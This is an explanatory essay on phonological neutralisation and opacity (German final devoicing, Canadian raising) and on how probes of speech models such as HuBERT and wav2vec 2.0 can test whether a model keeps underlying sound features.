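# Testing whether speech models keep an underlying sound feature after its surface form is neutralised

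## Underlying forms, neutralisation, opacity and speech models

The German words *Rad* ('wheel') and *Rat* ('advice') end in what sounds like the same [t], but the plural *Räder* has a [d] in the middle, while *Räte* has a [t]. Phonologists, who study how languages organise sounds, have traditionally explained this by proposing that speakers store the two words with different final consonants, /d/ in *Rad* and /t/ in *Rat*, and that a rule hides the difference by making such consonants voiceless at the end of a word. In *Assessing incomplete neutralization of final devoicing in German*, Röttger, Winter and colleagues (2014) describe this account and then question whether the difference disappears completely, since tiny physical differences between the two [t]s may survive.

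The same issue arises for speech models, neural networks that learn from recordings to transcribe speech, generate it, or predict missing stretches of it. These networks are not given a dictionary that lists *Rad* with a /d/. Training might still lead a network to represent the word that way, or it might lead the network to represent *Rad* and *Rat* as the same string of sounds. If the output no longer shows a difference, researchers have to look for one inside the model. They can record everything the network computes, which they cannot do with a speaker's brain. But the recorded numbers are unlabelled, and a difference between those for *Rad* and those for *Rat* could have causes unrelated to a stored /d/.

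### Phones, phonemes, features and underlying forms

A phone is an individual speech sound, regardless of whether it distinguishes words. A phoneme is a class of phones that speakers treat as the same sound when telling words apart. *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (Martin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with the English *l*. The "dark" *l* of *milk* and the "clear" *l* of *lean* are audibly different phones, but no two English words differ only in which *l* they contain. Both therefore belong to the phoneme /l/, and phonologists call them its allophones. The phones [s] and [z] belong to separate phonemes, because swapping one for the other turns *sue* into *zoo*.

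The sounds [s] and [z] differ in a feature called voicing. The vocal folds vibrate during [z] but not during [s]. Phonologists write the two values as [+voice] and [−voice], and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Phonological vs. Phonetic Representations* defines a speech sound as a combination of such plus and minus values. Languages differ in which features they use to distinguish words. Finnish, for example, has no word pairs like *sue* and *zoo*.

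Features are useful because sound rules tend to affect whole groups of sounds. German devoicing applies to /b/ and /g/ as well as to /d/, so Kleber, John and Harrington (2010), in *The implications for speech perception of incomplete neutralization of final devoicing*, give one rule for all obstruents, the consonants that block or squeeze the flow of air:

[+obstruent] → [−voice] / __ D

In the general template A → B / C__D, the sound A becomes B between C and D. The blank marks the position of the affected sound, and D is a boundary, such as the end of a word.

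The underlying form is the stored sound shape that phonologists assign to a word or word part before any such rule applies. They write it in slashes and write the surface form, which is what a speaker pronounces, in square brackets. For example, *Rad* has underlying /d/ and surface [t]. Nobody observes an underlying form directly, so phonologists infer it from surface forms. In the Polish data of MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Phonology Lecture 11* (2026), 'corpse' is [trup] in the singular and [trupi] in the plural, while 'club' is [klup] and [klubi]. Storing 'club' as /klub/ and devoicing its last consonant at the end of the word gets all four forms right. Storing it as /klup/ would require a rule that voices [p] between vowels, which would wrongly turn [trupi] into [trubi].

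Neutralisation is the loss of a contrast between two underlying sounds in some position. Polish /p/ and /b/ contrast before the plural ending but not at the end of a word. Neutralisation is complete when the sound itself keeps no trace of the difference. Evidence for an underlying /b/, as in Polish /klub/ pronounced [klup], can then come only from outside the [p], either from the plural or, in some languages, from a neighbouring sound.

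### Opacity

That a lost feature can affect a neighbouring sound is one of the reasons for the notion of opacity. The phonologist Paul Kiparsky defined it in the 1970s, and Baković (2011), in *Opacity and Ordering*, takes that definition as a starting point. A rule A → B / C__D is opaque if the surface forms of the language include either of these:

- (a) instances of A in the environment C__D;
- (b) instances of B that the rule has produced, but in some environment other than C__D.

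In case (a), which phonologists call underapplication, the rule seems not to have applied even though its trigger is present. In case (b), which they call overapplication, the rule has applied even though its trigger is missing.

Both patterns arise if rules apply in a fixed order, each to the output of the previous one. Baković uses an invented language with two rules. Palatalisation turns /t/ into [tʃ], a sound like English *ch*, before front vowels such as [i] and [e]. Deletion removes a vowel that stands before another vowel. If palatalisation applies first, the underlying form /tio/ becomes *tʃio*, and deletion then removes the *i*, giving [tʃo], which has a palatalised consonant but no front vowel to account for it. This is called counterbleeding because, in the reverse order, deletion would "bleed" palatalisation by removing its trigger before it could apply, giving [to].

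With the same order of rules, /tue/ becomes [te]. Palatalisation does not apply, because no front vowel directly follows the /t/. Deletion then removes the *u*, which puts *t* next to *e* too late for palatalisation to apply. On the surface, [te] looks like an exception to palatalisation, although the rule has no real exceptions. This is counterfeeding. In the reverse order, deletion would "feed" palatalisation by creating its trigger, and the output would be [tʃe].

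Counterfeeding and counterbleeding both occur in real languages. Catalan has counterfeeding. It drops a final [n], so 'cousin' is [kuzí] although its diminutive is [kuzinét]. It also drops a final stop after a nasal consonant made at the same place in the mouth, so 'tooth', underlyingly /dent/, is pronounced [den]. The [n] of [den] stays even though it is now final, because the rule that drops [n] applies first, while the /t/ still follows it. Polish has counterbleeding. The plural of 'horn' is [rɔgi], but the singular is [ruk] because the vowel rises to [u] before a final voiced consonant, which then devoices. 'Cat', which has an underlying /t/, keeps its vowel in [kɔt]. In pairs like [ruk] and [kɔt], the final consonants no longer differ in voicing, but the underlying difference is preserved in the vowels.

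Baković argues that overapplication can occur without counterbleeding and underapplication without counterfeeding, and vice versa, although textbooks often equate the terms in each pair. A rule can underapply without counterfeeding because it has lexical exceptions, because it is optional, or because a more specific rule blocks it. Feeding, supposedly a transparent order, can also produce opacity. In Turkish, underlying /ajak-n/ 'your foot' receives an extra vowel to break up its final cluster, giving *ajakɨn*. The [k] then drops between vowels, leaving [ajaɨn], where the inserted vowel no longer has a cluster to break up. An opaque surface pattern therefore does not by itself show which rules produced it, or in what order.

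### *Writer* and *rider*

The best-known counterbleeding case in English comes from Canada, where the diphthong [aɪ] has a raised variant, [ʌɪ], before voiceless consonants, so *write* is [rʌɪt] and *ride* is [raɪd]. The diphthong [aʊ] is also raised before voiceless consonants, as in the noun *house* but not the verb. Canadian English, like American English, also has flapping, in which /t/ and /d/ both become [ɾ], a quick voiced tap of the tongue, between a stressed and an unstressed vowel. *Writer* and *rider* both meet the conditions for flapping, but only *writer* has an underlying voiceless consonant after its diphthong.

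| Raising before flapping | *writer* | *rider* |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying form | /raɪt-ɚ/ | /raɪd-ɚ/ |
| Raising before a voiceless consonant | rʌɪtɚ | no change |
| Flapping of /t/ and /d/ | rʌɪɾɚ | raɪɾɚ |
| Surface form | [rʌɪɾɚ] | [raɪɾɚ] |

Raising applies to *writer* because /t/ is still voiceless at that point. Flapping then replaces the /t/ with a voiced sound, and the raised vowel is left standing before a consonant that should not have raised it. The two words now differ only in their vowels, although the underlying difference lay in their consonants. The opposite order has another outcome:

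| Flapping before raising | *writer* | *rider* |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying form | /raɪt-ɚ/ | /raɪd-ɚ/ |
| Flapping of /t/ and /d/ | raɪɾɚ | raɪɾɚ |
| Raising before a voiceless consonant | no change | no change |
| Surface form | [raɪɾɚ] | [raɪɾɚ] |

Here the words become homophones. Idsardi's *Canadian Raising, Opacity and Rephonemicization* traces both derivations to J. K. Chambers, who assigned them to two dialects that Martin Joos had reported in 1942. It is doubtful that anyone speaks the homophonous dialect. In *Learning opacity in Stratal Maximum Entropy Grammar*, Nazarov and Pater (2017) treat it as perhaps hypothetical and use it as a baseline.

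Linguists disagree about whether *writer* contains an underlying /t/ that still affects the vowel after the /t/ is neutralised. Joos held that the diphthong had split into two phonemes, so speakers store the raised vowel. Zellig Harris and then Noam Chomsky preferred to posit a single diphthong whose quality depends on the underlying consonant. Pater (2014), in *Canadian raising with language-specific weighted constraints*, proposes an analysis between these two that maps underlying forms directly to surface forms. Each candidate pronunciation receives a penalty for every constraint it violates, and the candidate with the lowest total wins. The penalty is 4 for a low diphthong before a voiceless consonant, 2 for a raised diphthong anywhere, 2 for a low diphthong before a flap, and 1 for changing the stored height of the vowel.

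If *psych* is stored with a low diphthong, the penalty is 4 for keeping it low and 3 for raising it (2 for the raised vowel and 1 for the change), so it raises. For a raised diphthong stored at the end of a word, the penalty is 2 if it stays raised and 1 if it lowers, so it lowers. Before a flap, as in *title*, the penalty for a stored raised diphthong is 2 if it stays raised and 3 if it lowers, so it stays raised. The stored vowel can therefore carry the vowel contrast before flaps, and the grammar does not need an underlying /t/ to produce it.

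Idsardi's best counterevidence comes from phrases. In his own speech, *lie* has the raised vowel in "Don't lie to me", where the /t/ of *to* becomes a flap. It has the low vowel in "Don't lie about me" and in "He lied to me", where the past-tense *-d* separates the vowel from the /t/. A fixed vowel stored in the word *lie* cannot explain this pattern. Pater replies that most descriptions confine raising to single words, which matches his own impressions, and asks for a controlled study of speakers like Idsardi. That seems fair, because a handful of judgements, some of them from Idsardi himself, is weak evidence for a general claim. The contrast would be hard to explain away, though, if it were confirmed.

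Joos's and Chomsky's accounts predict the surface pattern equally well, so testing whether a speech model produces or recognises the right vowel in *writer* cannot distinguish between them.

It is also uncertain whether human speakers learn opaque interactions as ordered rules. In an experiment reported in the MIT lecture, Sanders (2002) tested the Polish pattern by giving speakers invented plurals and asking for the singulars. The speakers always devoiced the final consonant and never raised the vowel, which suggests that raising is no longer productive and that speakers memorise the old words that show it. The lecture points out that opacity may not be the cause, because raising also fails in loanwords that end in [l] or [j], where devoicing does not interfere.

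Nazarov and Pater tested learnability by simulating a learner that adjusted the constraint weights of two grammars, one for words and one for phrases, with the word grammar's output passing into the phrase grammar. They ran it from 100 random starting settings for each dataset. With only *mitre* and *cider* as data, it learned the opaque Canadian pattern in 51 runs and the homophonous version in all 100. After they added *life*, which shows raising where there is no flap, and *lie for*, which shows that raising does not apply across a word boundary, it learned the opaque pattern in 92 runs and the homophonous version in 93. How hard the opaque pattern was to learn thus depended heavily on the other data. However, they gave the learner the underlying forms, which a network that learns from audio does not have.

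### From audio to hidden states

Most of these models are self-supervised, meaning that they learn from unlabelled audio by predicting hidden parts of it. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 are the standard examples, and they share a basic layout. The smaller version of HuBERT, as Martin and colleagues describe it, has about 95 million parameters and receives the raw waveform as 16,000 numbers per second. Seven convolutional layers slide short learned filters along the waveform and reduce it to 50 vectors per second, one for each 20-millisecond frame. A flap may fill only one or two frames.

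At this stage a frame's vector reflects the sound in and immediately around that frame. In each of the twelve transformer layers that follow, every frame's vector takes in a weighted mixture of information from the recording's other frames. The vector a layer computes for a frame is called a hidden state. The hidden state for the flap in *writer* can therefore contain information about the preceding vowel, the ending and the whole word, so its position in time does not guarantee that its content is about the flap.

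During training, stretches of frames are masked before they enter the transformer, and the network predicts what was there from the frames on either side. For HuBERT, a clustering program first sorts frames of audio into groups of similar sounds, and the network predicts the group label of each masked frame. In wav2vec 2.0, the network picks the correct vector for each masked frame from a set that also contains wrong ones taken from elsewhere in the same recording. These vectors come from a learned inventory of sound units. Neither task involves spelling, word meanings or phoneme labels. If such a network represents the /t/ of *writer* as a /t/, that representation is therefore of some use in predicting sound.

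To fine-tune a speech model for transcription, engineers add an output layer that assigns letters to frames and continue training on recordings paired with text. German spelling has a *d* in *Rad* and a *t* in *Rat*, and English spelling likewise keeps the *t* in *writer* and the *d* in *rider*. The training target of a fine-tuned recogniser therefore includes the underlying consonant, unlike that of a purely self-supervised model.

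Some other networks generate speech without receiving any, so they have no hidden state of a listener. Such a generator starts from latent variables, a list of numbers that the researcher draws at random or sets by hand. Successive layers expand the list into longer sequences until the last one is a waveform. In a common training scheme, a second network learns to tell these waveforms from real recordings, and the generator learns to make that harder. If the generator has anything like an underlying form, it must lie in the latent variables or in the layers between them and the waveform.

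### Probes and the two outcomes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's hidden states, while the model itself stays unchanged. Martin and colleagues ran recorded words through HuBERT and averaged the hidden states for all frames of a given consonant at a given layer into one vector *h*. A probe then assigned each possible label a probability proportional to exp(*w*·*h*), where *w* is a list of weights learned for that label. Because *w*·*h* is only a weighted sum, the probe can do little computation of its own, so if it succeeds, the information was already fairly accessible in the hidden states. They tested the probe on consonants it had not seen in training, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation.

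Suppose a probe trained on the flaps in *writer*, *rider* and similar words separates underlying /t/ from underlying /d/ almost perfectly. This score could have two very different explanations.

One is genuine opacity, in which the model holds the underlying feature and some behaviour depends on it, although the sound that carried the feature no longer shows it. For *writer*, the model would still have an internal state representing the consonant's underlying voicelessness when the audible consonant is a voiced flap, and that state would affect what the model predicts, transcribes or generates.

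The other is absent representation, where no internal state stands for the underlying feature, even if the category can be guessed from other information. The transformer may have copied the quality of the vowel into the frames of the flap, and the probe may have learned that [ʌɪ] goes with the label /t/, in which case it would score just as high. Testing the probe on *betting* and *bedding* would reveal this, since raising does not affect their vowel. In German, frequency alone can have a similar effect. Kleber and colleagues point out that a surface [p] after long [iː] almost always corresponds to underlying /b/, so a probe that relies on the vowel could label most such cases correctly even if the model did not represent /b/ at all.

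The two definitions do not cover every case. A network might store the voicelessness of the /t/ in *writer* without that information affecting its later behaviour. This would not be absent representation, because the feature is there, nor would it be genuine opacity, which requires some behaviour to depend on the feature. A probe's score would be the same whether or not behaviour depends on the feature, because the probe reads the hidden state without changing it.

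## Where information about a neutralised feature can come from

A listening model receives only audio, so anything its hidden states contain about the /t/ of *writer* must come from the recording. This limits how well any probe can score, and a researcher can often estimate that limit before training a probe.

### The information bound

Let U be the underlying feature, such as the voicing of the last consonant in *Rad* or *Rat*. S is the stretch of audio that contains the neutralised sound, here [t]. C is the rest of the utterance, including the other sounds in the word and the surrounding words. H is the set of hidden states at the layers and frames the researcher probes.

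Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. For a feature whose two values have probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the uncertainty is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It is 1 bit when both values are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The mutual information I(U;X) is the average drop in uncertainty about U when one learns X, and Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that probing amounts to estimating this quantity. For a listening model it obeys

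I(U;H) ≤ I(U;S,C) = I(U;C) + I(U;S|C)

The inequality holds because the network computes H from S and C, and no computation on S and C can add information about U. The right-hand side splits the total into two parts. I(U;C) is how much an ideal listener could infer about U from the context if a cough covered the [t], and I(U;S|C) is how much hearing the [t] adds to that.

Training does not give a model a further source of information, even though the model may have processed *Räder* thousands of times. I(U;C) is already the information available to a listener who knows exactly how contexts and features go together, including the whole vocabulary, so training can bring a network closer to that ceiling but cannot raise it.

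In German, context is often enough to identify the word because the articles differ, as in the neuter *das Rad* and the masculine *der Rat*. If a speaker records the two words in isolation, the only context left is the beginning of the word, and any above-chance success in telling them apart must come from the [t] or from a fine difference in the sounds before it.

Complete neutralisation makes I(U;S|C) zero, but a researcher who measures the sound without its context can miss a remaining trace of U. For example, a 70-millisecond silent phase in a [t] may be long for a fast speaker and short for a slow one. A listener could therefore learn nothing about U from the duration alone, but quite a lot from the duration together with the speaking rate.

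The opposite error is also possible, because a sound can carry information about U without any trace of the lost voicing, simply by being a [p] rather than a [t]. In Dutch, which also devoices final obstruents, Ernestus and Baayen (2003) found in *Predicting the Unpredictable* that the final consonant is underlyingly voiced in 97% of words ending in a velar fricative (the sound of *ch* in *Bach*) and in 9% of those ending in a bilabial stop. If a test mixes several consonants, C should therefore include their place and manner of articulation. If it does, and neutralisation is complete, then I(U;H) ≤ I(U;C), and a listening model can get information about U only from context.

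### A worked example

Suppose /t/ and /d/ are equally likely, and the context determines which one it is in 80% of tokens but gives no information about the rest. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 bits, so I(U;C) is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits. The best guess from context is right for that 80% of tokens and for half of the other 20%, or 90% in total. If the [t] carries no trace of the underlying sound, no probe can average above 90% on new tokens, however complex it is. A probe that scores 95% on a large test set must be using a trace in the sound.

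With 100 test tokens, the standard error around a score of 90% is 3 percentage points, so a score of 93% could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 tokens, the standard error is a little under 1 point, and 93% is unlikely to be due to chance.

The accuracy ceiling for 0.8 bits also depends on how the context spreads its information across tokens. If the context left every token equally uncertain, with the likelier consonant correct 97% of the time, it would still provide 0.8 bits, but the ceiling would be 97% rather than 90%. These are the highest and lowest possible ceilings for 0.8 bits when the two consonants are equally likely overall. Estimating the ceiling directly is therefore safer than converting it from bits.

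Real contexts can be very informative about a neutralised feature. Ernestus and Baayen took 1,697 Dutch words whose final obstruent also appears before a vowel, where its voicing is audible. About 35% of these obstruents are underlyingly voiced, so always guessing "voiceless" is right 65% of the time. They had a program predict each word's voicing from the most similar other words in the list. It was right for 76.3% of words when given only the type of the final obstruent, and for 82.6% when also given the last vowel and any consonant before the obstruent. By their measure, the obstruent type provides 0.187 bits of information, the preceding consonant 0.103 and the vowel 0.095, out of the roughly 0.93 bits of uncertainty that their counts imply.

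These figures use no audio and no neural network. A probe that identifies underlying voicing in Dutch with 80% accuracy therefore does no better than a prediction based on a few facts about the end of the word.

The 82.6% is what one program achieved from three properties, not an upper limit. Someone who recognises the whole word can do much better, since only pairs like *verwijd* 'widen' and *verwijt* 'reproach' then remain ambiguous. Any real predictor gives only a lower bound on the information in the context, so a probe that beats the estimate may just be making better use of the context.

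Estimation error can produce results that theory rules out. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a text model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence, with fastText, which gives every word one fixed vector. According to their theory, BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as fastText's. But their estimates were lower for BERT in six of eleven languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. An excess of that size over a context baseline may therefore be estimation error rather than an acoustic trace.

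### Present, readable and used

The bound concerns what information is present, which shows little about what a model represents. Pimentel and colleagues prove that if a network gives every sentence its own distinct vectors, those vectors contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence itself. By the same reasoning, a recording contains everything about *writer* that any layer of a speech model could compute from it, but this does not mean that the recording represents a /t/. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. They suggest studying how easily a probe can extract the information, but do not define ease of extraction.

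Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do offer a definition. Fix a set V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains for V, given data X, is the lowest average penalty that any member of V can achieve, where the penalty is −log of the probability it assigned to the right answer:

H_V(U|X) = min over *f* in V of the average of −log *f*[X](U)

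H_V denotes an uncertainty and is unrelated to the hidden states H. The readable information is H_V(U) − H_V(U|X), the amount by which access to X reduces the penalty. Their example is an encrypted message whose public key is known. Unlimited computing power would be enough to recover the text, so in Shannon's sense the message contains all the information in the text. A reader with realistic computing power can get almost none of it. Decryption creates readable information without adding any information in Shannon's sense.

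A speech network may do something similar, so that a linear probe fails on the waveform but succeeds at the eighth layer. This does not exceed the ceiling, because a linear probe with a constant term can always match the overall proportions of /t/ and /d/, and for such a probe readable information cannot exceed I(U;H).

A probe's accuracy on a property is a poor guide to how much of the hidden state that property accounts for. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) recovered the speaker's identity from wav2vec 2.0 with 94.5% accuracy and the phone with 70.3%. They point out that the two scores have no common scale, so one cannot infer that the speaker shapes the hidden states more than the phone does.

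A network uses a piece of information if changing it inside the network changes what the network does. Information can be readable without being used. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a clear example. When a language model gave the wrong answer, a linear probe could still read the right one from the last layer with 73.9% accuracy, 37 times the chance rate.

*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026), for example, shows that altering a speech model's hidden states can change a probe's answer almost completely while barely affecting the transcription. Linear probes could tell male from female speakers very well from the hidden states of wav2vec 2.0. At one early layer, the researchers shifted the states of male speakers in the "female" direction that a probe had found. The share of these clips that a probe at the next layer labelled female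 rose from 8.09% to 99.87%, while the word error rate rose only from 36.76% to 36.88%. The shift had almost disappeared by the last layer, so later layers may have undone it. The experiment also leaves open whether the network uses the speaker's sex in some other way.

A model can also use information that a linear probe reads poorly. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found some middle-layer states that affected the answer even though a linear probe read the count from them poorly. It also found final-layer states that had no effect, although a probe read the count from them well. A linear probe's failure on *writer* and *rider* therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the representation.

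### What training gives a network reason to keep

The bound is the most information about U that a network could have. The network may keep less, because training does not reward preserving a distinction that never affects any output. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a formal version of this limit on what training preserves. Its "predictive vector" summarises everything in a context that bears on what comes next. If two contexts lead to the same vector, they cannot affect the future differently, so a perfect predictor does not need to distinguish them.

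A network that predicts masked audio can use the /d/ of *Rad* only if another stretch of the same recording depends on it, such as a later *Räder*. The /t/ of *writer* is useful more often, because the raised vowel depends on it and training will sometimes mask that vowel. But a network that recognises the word *writer* can predict the vowel just as well without a separate record of the consonant. Such a record would improve prediction, and so be favoured by training, only for words that the network has rarely or never encountered.

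A model may keep a distinction that does not affect its next prediction if the distinction could matter later. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on an artificial sequence in which two random bits determine the third. An ideal observer of this sequence passes through 36 distinct states of knowledge, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next bit. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between the observer's states (R² = 0.95), but only loosely matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The full pattern appeared only when they combined the activations of all layers. It had partly collapsed in the last layer, which is a good reason to probe other layers of a speech model as well.

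Architecture also affects what information a network represents. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes networks that learned to predict the next step of a random walk on a grid. The transformers represented the walker's position and the elapsed time, which is more than they needed to predict the next step. Recurrent networks predicted equally well without representing these quantities in a separate stage.

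A network may also keep information that its task does not require. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks on artificial sequences, then on a task whose reward ignored part of what they had learned. After supervised training, a linear probe could still read one ignored distinction at 98% of the original level, while the sensitivity of the network's decisions to the ignored information had dropped to 15%. Erasure took 50,000 steps with strong weight decay, which continually shrinks every weight, and affected only distinctions that were unnecessary for both the reward and next-symbol prediction.

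These networks had learned the distinctions while they were still useful, so the result is relevant to a speech model fine-tuned for transcription. It is weaker evidence about whether a network would learn a useless distinction in the first place. Still, it means that a probe may find a feature that remains only because the model learned it at an earlier stage of training.

### Why a generator is different

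All of this assumes a network that computes its hidden states from sound. A generator computes sound from its latent variables, Z, so the same inequality limits the output instead, giving I(U;S,C) ≤ I(U;Z). Two settings of Z might both produce [raːt], but one would give *Räder* and the other *Räte* if the researcher changed the variables that control the ending. The latent variables would then carry a full bit about the consonant while the waveform of [raːt] carries none.

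A generator won't necessarily work like this. *InfoGAN* (2016) notes that a standard generator is "free to ignore" any code among its latent variables, and adds a training term that rewards mutual information between the code and the output. *Identity-Based Patterns in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) applies the idea to speech. Its generator receives 100 latent variables, two of which form a code, and an additional network learns to recover the code from the audio.

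For a neutralised feature, this remedy penalises the kind of code that an underlying form would require. If the code distinguishes *Rad* from *Rat* only in the plural, the additional network can only guess the code value when the generator produces a singular, and with two equally likely values each guess adds one bit to the training loss. Existing evidence that latent variables control the output mostly concerns audible properties. For example, *Generative Adversarial Phonology* (2020) shows that a subset of latent variables determines whether the output contains an [s].

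A text-to-speech system takes spelling as input, and spelling distinguishes *Rad* from *Rat*, so the bound would have to include the input text as well as S and C.

### Rival explanations of a successful probe

Suppose a probe on a listening model does well. An underlying feature is one explanation, and there are at least four others.

The sound may keep an acoustic trace of the underlying feature, which would mean the neutralisation is incomplete. If so, the network may only be passing on a physical difference.

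Information about a neutralised feature may come from a neighbouring sound. In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding the difference between two phone vectors to a third gives a vector close to a fourth, as in [b] − [d] + [t] ≈ [p]. This worked for single frames, and for the previous and next phones as well as the current one.

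The information may come from the network recognising the word. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) identified words from single frames with over 90% accuracy in the best layers of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, and subtracting phoneme information left the pattern largely intact. A probe could therefore associate the label /t/ with the whole word *writer*.

Finally, the probe itself may have learned the pattern from its labelled examples, either by memorising words or by combining facts such as "velar fricative" and "long vowel". To detect memorisation, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking whether a probe can also learn labels assigned to words at random. Pimentel and colleagues object that memory is a legitimate part of knowing a language and that learning the task is no different from finding the structure. They are right if the question is about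 total information. But when testing for an underlying form, it matters whether the memory is in the probe or the speech model, because a list of voiced words in the probe's weights is not evidence that the model has stored such a list.

The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | New words | Changed context | Altered hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying feature | Success where the context gives evidence of the feature, chance elsewhere | Same answer when one kind of evidence replaces another | Behaviour that depends on the feature changes |
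| Acoustic trace | Success | Success survives when the sound moves to another recording | Removing the trace from the states ends the success |
| Neighbouring sound | Success if the same neighbour is there | The answer follows the neighbour | Removing the neighbour's features ends the success |
| Recognised word | Chance | Success survives while the word stays recognisable | Removing word identity ends the success |
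| Pattern learned by the probe | Success on words that fit the pattern, failure on those that break it | The answer follows the correlated properties | The probe's answer changes, the model's behaviour does not |

Success on invented words shows that a probe isn't relying on a memorised list, but the probe can still use statistical patterns in the vocabulary, as Dutch speakers do. Ernestus and Baayen played 192 invented verbs to 28 Dutch speakers, in phrases like *ik tief*, and asked them to write the past tense, which ends in *-de* after an underlyingly voiced consonant and *-te* after a voiceless one. Every verb ended in a voiceless sound, and no speaker could have stored a form for it, but the answers still followed the statistics of the Dutch vocabulary. When the final consonant came directly after a long vowel, speakers chose *-de* in 81% of cases for velar fricatives and 3% for bilabial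 stops.

Failure on new words can also mislead. If an invented word ends in a completely neutralised [t] and nothing in the context bears on its voicing, the bound limits every listener to chance, even one that represents underlying features perfectly. A fair test has to supply evidence of the voicing, for instance by playing an invented plural with an audible [d] before the singular. A probe that then labels the singular's [t] as /d/ might still be reading a copy of the earlier [d], so the test also needs the last column of the table.

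## Acoustic traces that an apparently neutralised sound keeps

How well a probe can do on *Rad* and *Rat* depends on whether the two words sound the same, which phoneticians have debated for more than forty years. In *Neutralization of obstruent voicing in German is incomplete*, Port, Mitleb and O'Dell (1981) recorded nine Germans saying such pairs. Vowels were 10% longer before underlyingly voiced consonants than before voiceless ones, and the vocal folds vibrated slightly longer into the consonant. The closures, when the mouth is shut, did not differ in length. All the consonants sounded voiceless to the researchers, but German listeners picked the intended word about 70% of the time.

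In *Neutralization of Syllable-final Voicing in German*, Port and O'Dell (1985) repeated the test with ten speakers and ten word pairs. The measurements for the two categories differed on average but overlapped considerably, and listeners were right about 60% of the time. If their errors fell evenly on both words, they recovered only 0.03 bits of information about the underlying consonant, though a network might extract more.

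### The dispute over spelling

Speakers who read words aloud may follow the spelling and produce a difference they would not otherwise make. Fourakis and Iverson (1984), in *On the 'Incomplete Neutralization' of German Final Obstruents*, argued that this explained the earlier results. Instead of reading, their four speakers heard a verb such as *meiden* 'to avoid' and responded with its past form, *mied*. The vowels and closures no longer differed significantly.

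Röttger and colleagues consider this null result weak. Fourakis and Iverson compared *mied* with words like *riet* 'advised', which also begin with a different consonant, and tested each speaker separately, which left few measurements per test. Other researchers pooled the published data across speakers and found a significant difference. But spelling could still explain that difference, because literate speakers know how to spell *mied* even if they only hear *meiden*.

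Röttger and colleagues used invented words. Sixteen speakers heard a plural in a sentence, such as *Aus Dortmund kamen die Drude* ('From Dortmund came the *Drude*'), and answered with a sentence containing the singular, *Drud*. At another point in the session, they heard *Drute* and produced *Drut*. The session included many filler items, and no speaker noticed the contrast. Their vowels were 8.6 milliseconds longer in words like *Drud* than in words like *Drut*, a difference of about 5% of the average vowel duration.

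The speakers could have been imitating the plurals, in which the vowels were 28 milliseconds longer before voiced stops. Two further experiments, each with sixteen new speakers, altered those vowels:

| Experiment | Vowel before voiced stops in the plurals, relative to voiceless | Difference in the singulars (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 ms longer | 8.6 ms (2.0) |
| 2 | 32% longer, 16% longer, equal or 16% shorter, mixed for every speaker | 4.3 ms (1.0) |
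| 3 | 32% longer for half the speakers, 32% shorter for the rest | 1.75 ms (1.3), not significant |

In the second experiment, speakers lengthened the vowel in words like *Drud* even when the plural had the opposite pattern. The third experiment did not replicate the effect, and Röttger and colleagues attribute this to low statistical power. The shrinking differences also suggest that imitation contributed to the first result. With a standard error of 1.3, the third result is compatible with both no trace and a trace of about 4 milliseconds.

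Sixteen listeners then heard a subset of the recordings from the first experiment, chosen so that the vowel difference was significant. They were right 55% of the time, so listeners can apparently hear the trace, but only barely. Röttger and colleagues suspect that a bias towards "voiceless" answers may explain even this result. However, there were equal numbers of both kinds of word, so a bias alone would have left the average at 50%. A sensitivity measure that corrects for bias was also slightly above zero.

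Spelling is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Röttger and colleagues mention preliminary results from German preschoolers who could not yet read and still produced longer vowels before devoiced stops. Korean spelling preserves a contrast that is neutralised in speech, but a study of that contrast found no acoustic trace of it.

The trace also doesn't prove that speakers store a /d/ in *Rad*. Röttger and colleagues favour the explanation that saying *Rad* partly activates the related word *Räder*, whose audible [d] slightly influences the pronunciation of *Rad*. This requires only stored surface forms and links between them.

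Spelling can enlarge the trace, even if it does not create it. Russian also devoices final obstruents, as in *kod* 'code' and *kot* 'cat'. In one experiment, 216 Russians judged recordings of speakers who had either read words aloud or produced them from pictures and clues. When the speakers had read from lists that included such pairs, listeners answered "voiced" 21 to 25 percentage points more often for underlyingly voiced consonants than for voiceless ones. The gap was only 6 to 10 points when the speakers had seen no written words and the lists included no such pairs.

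The main cue in Russian was vocal fold vibration. The length of the preceding vowel did not differ, so measuring vowel length alone could miss the trace. A researcher who gives a speaker a list of minimal pairs to read is likely to record an unusually strong trace.

### Differences between words that have the same underlying sounds

Palatalisation, like final devoicing, can leave traces. Russian consonants become palatalised (pronounced with the tongue raised towards the hard palate) before a [j], where they should then match underlyingly palatalised consonants. *Russian assimilatory palatalization is incomplete neutralization* (Oh, Shaw and colleagues, 2023) tracked speakers' tongues with sensors and found that the consonants palatalised before [j] kept some of the tongue retraction of their plain counterparts.

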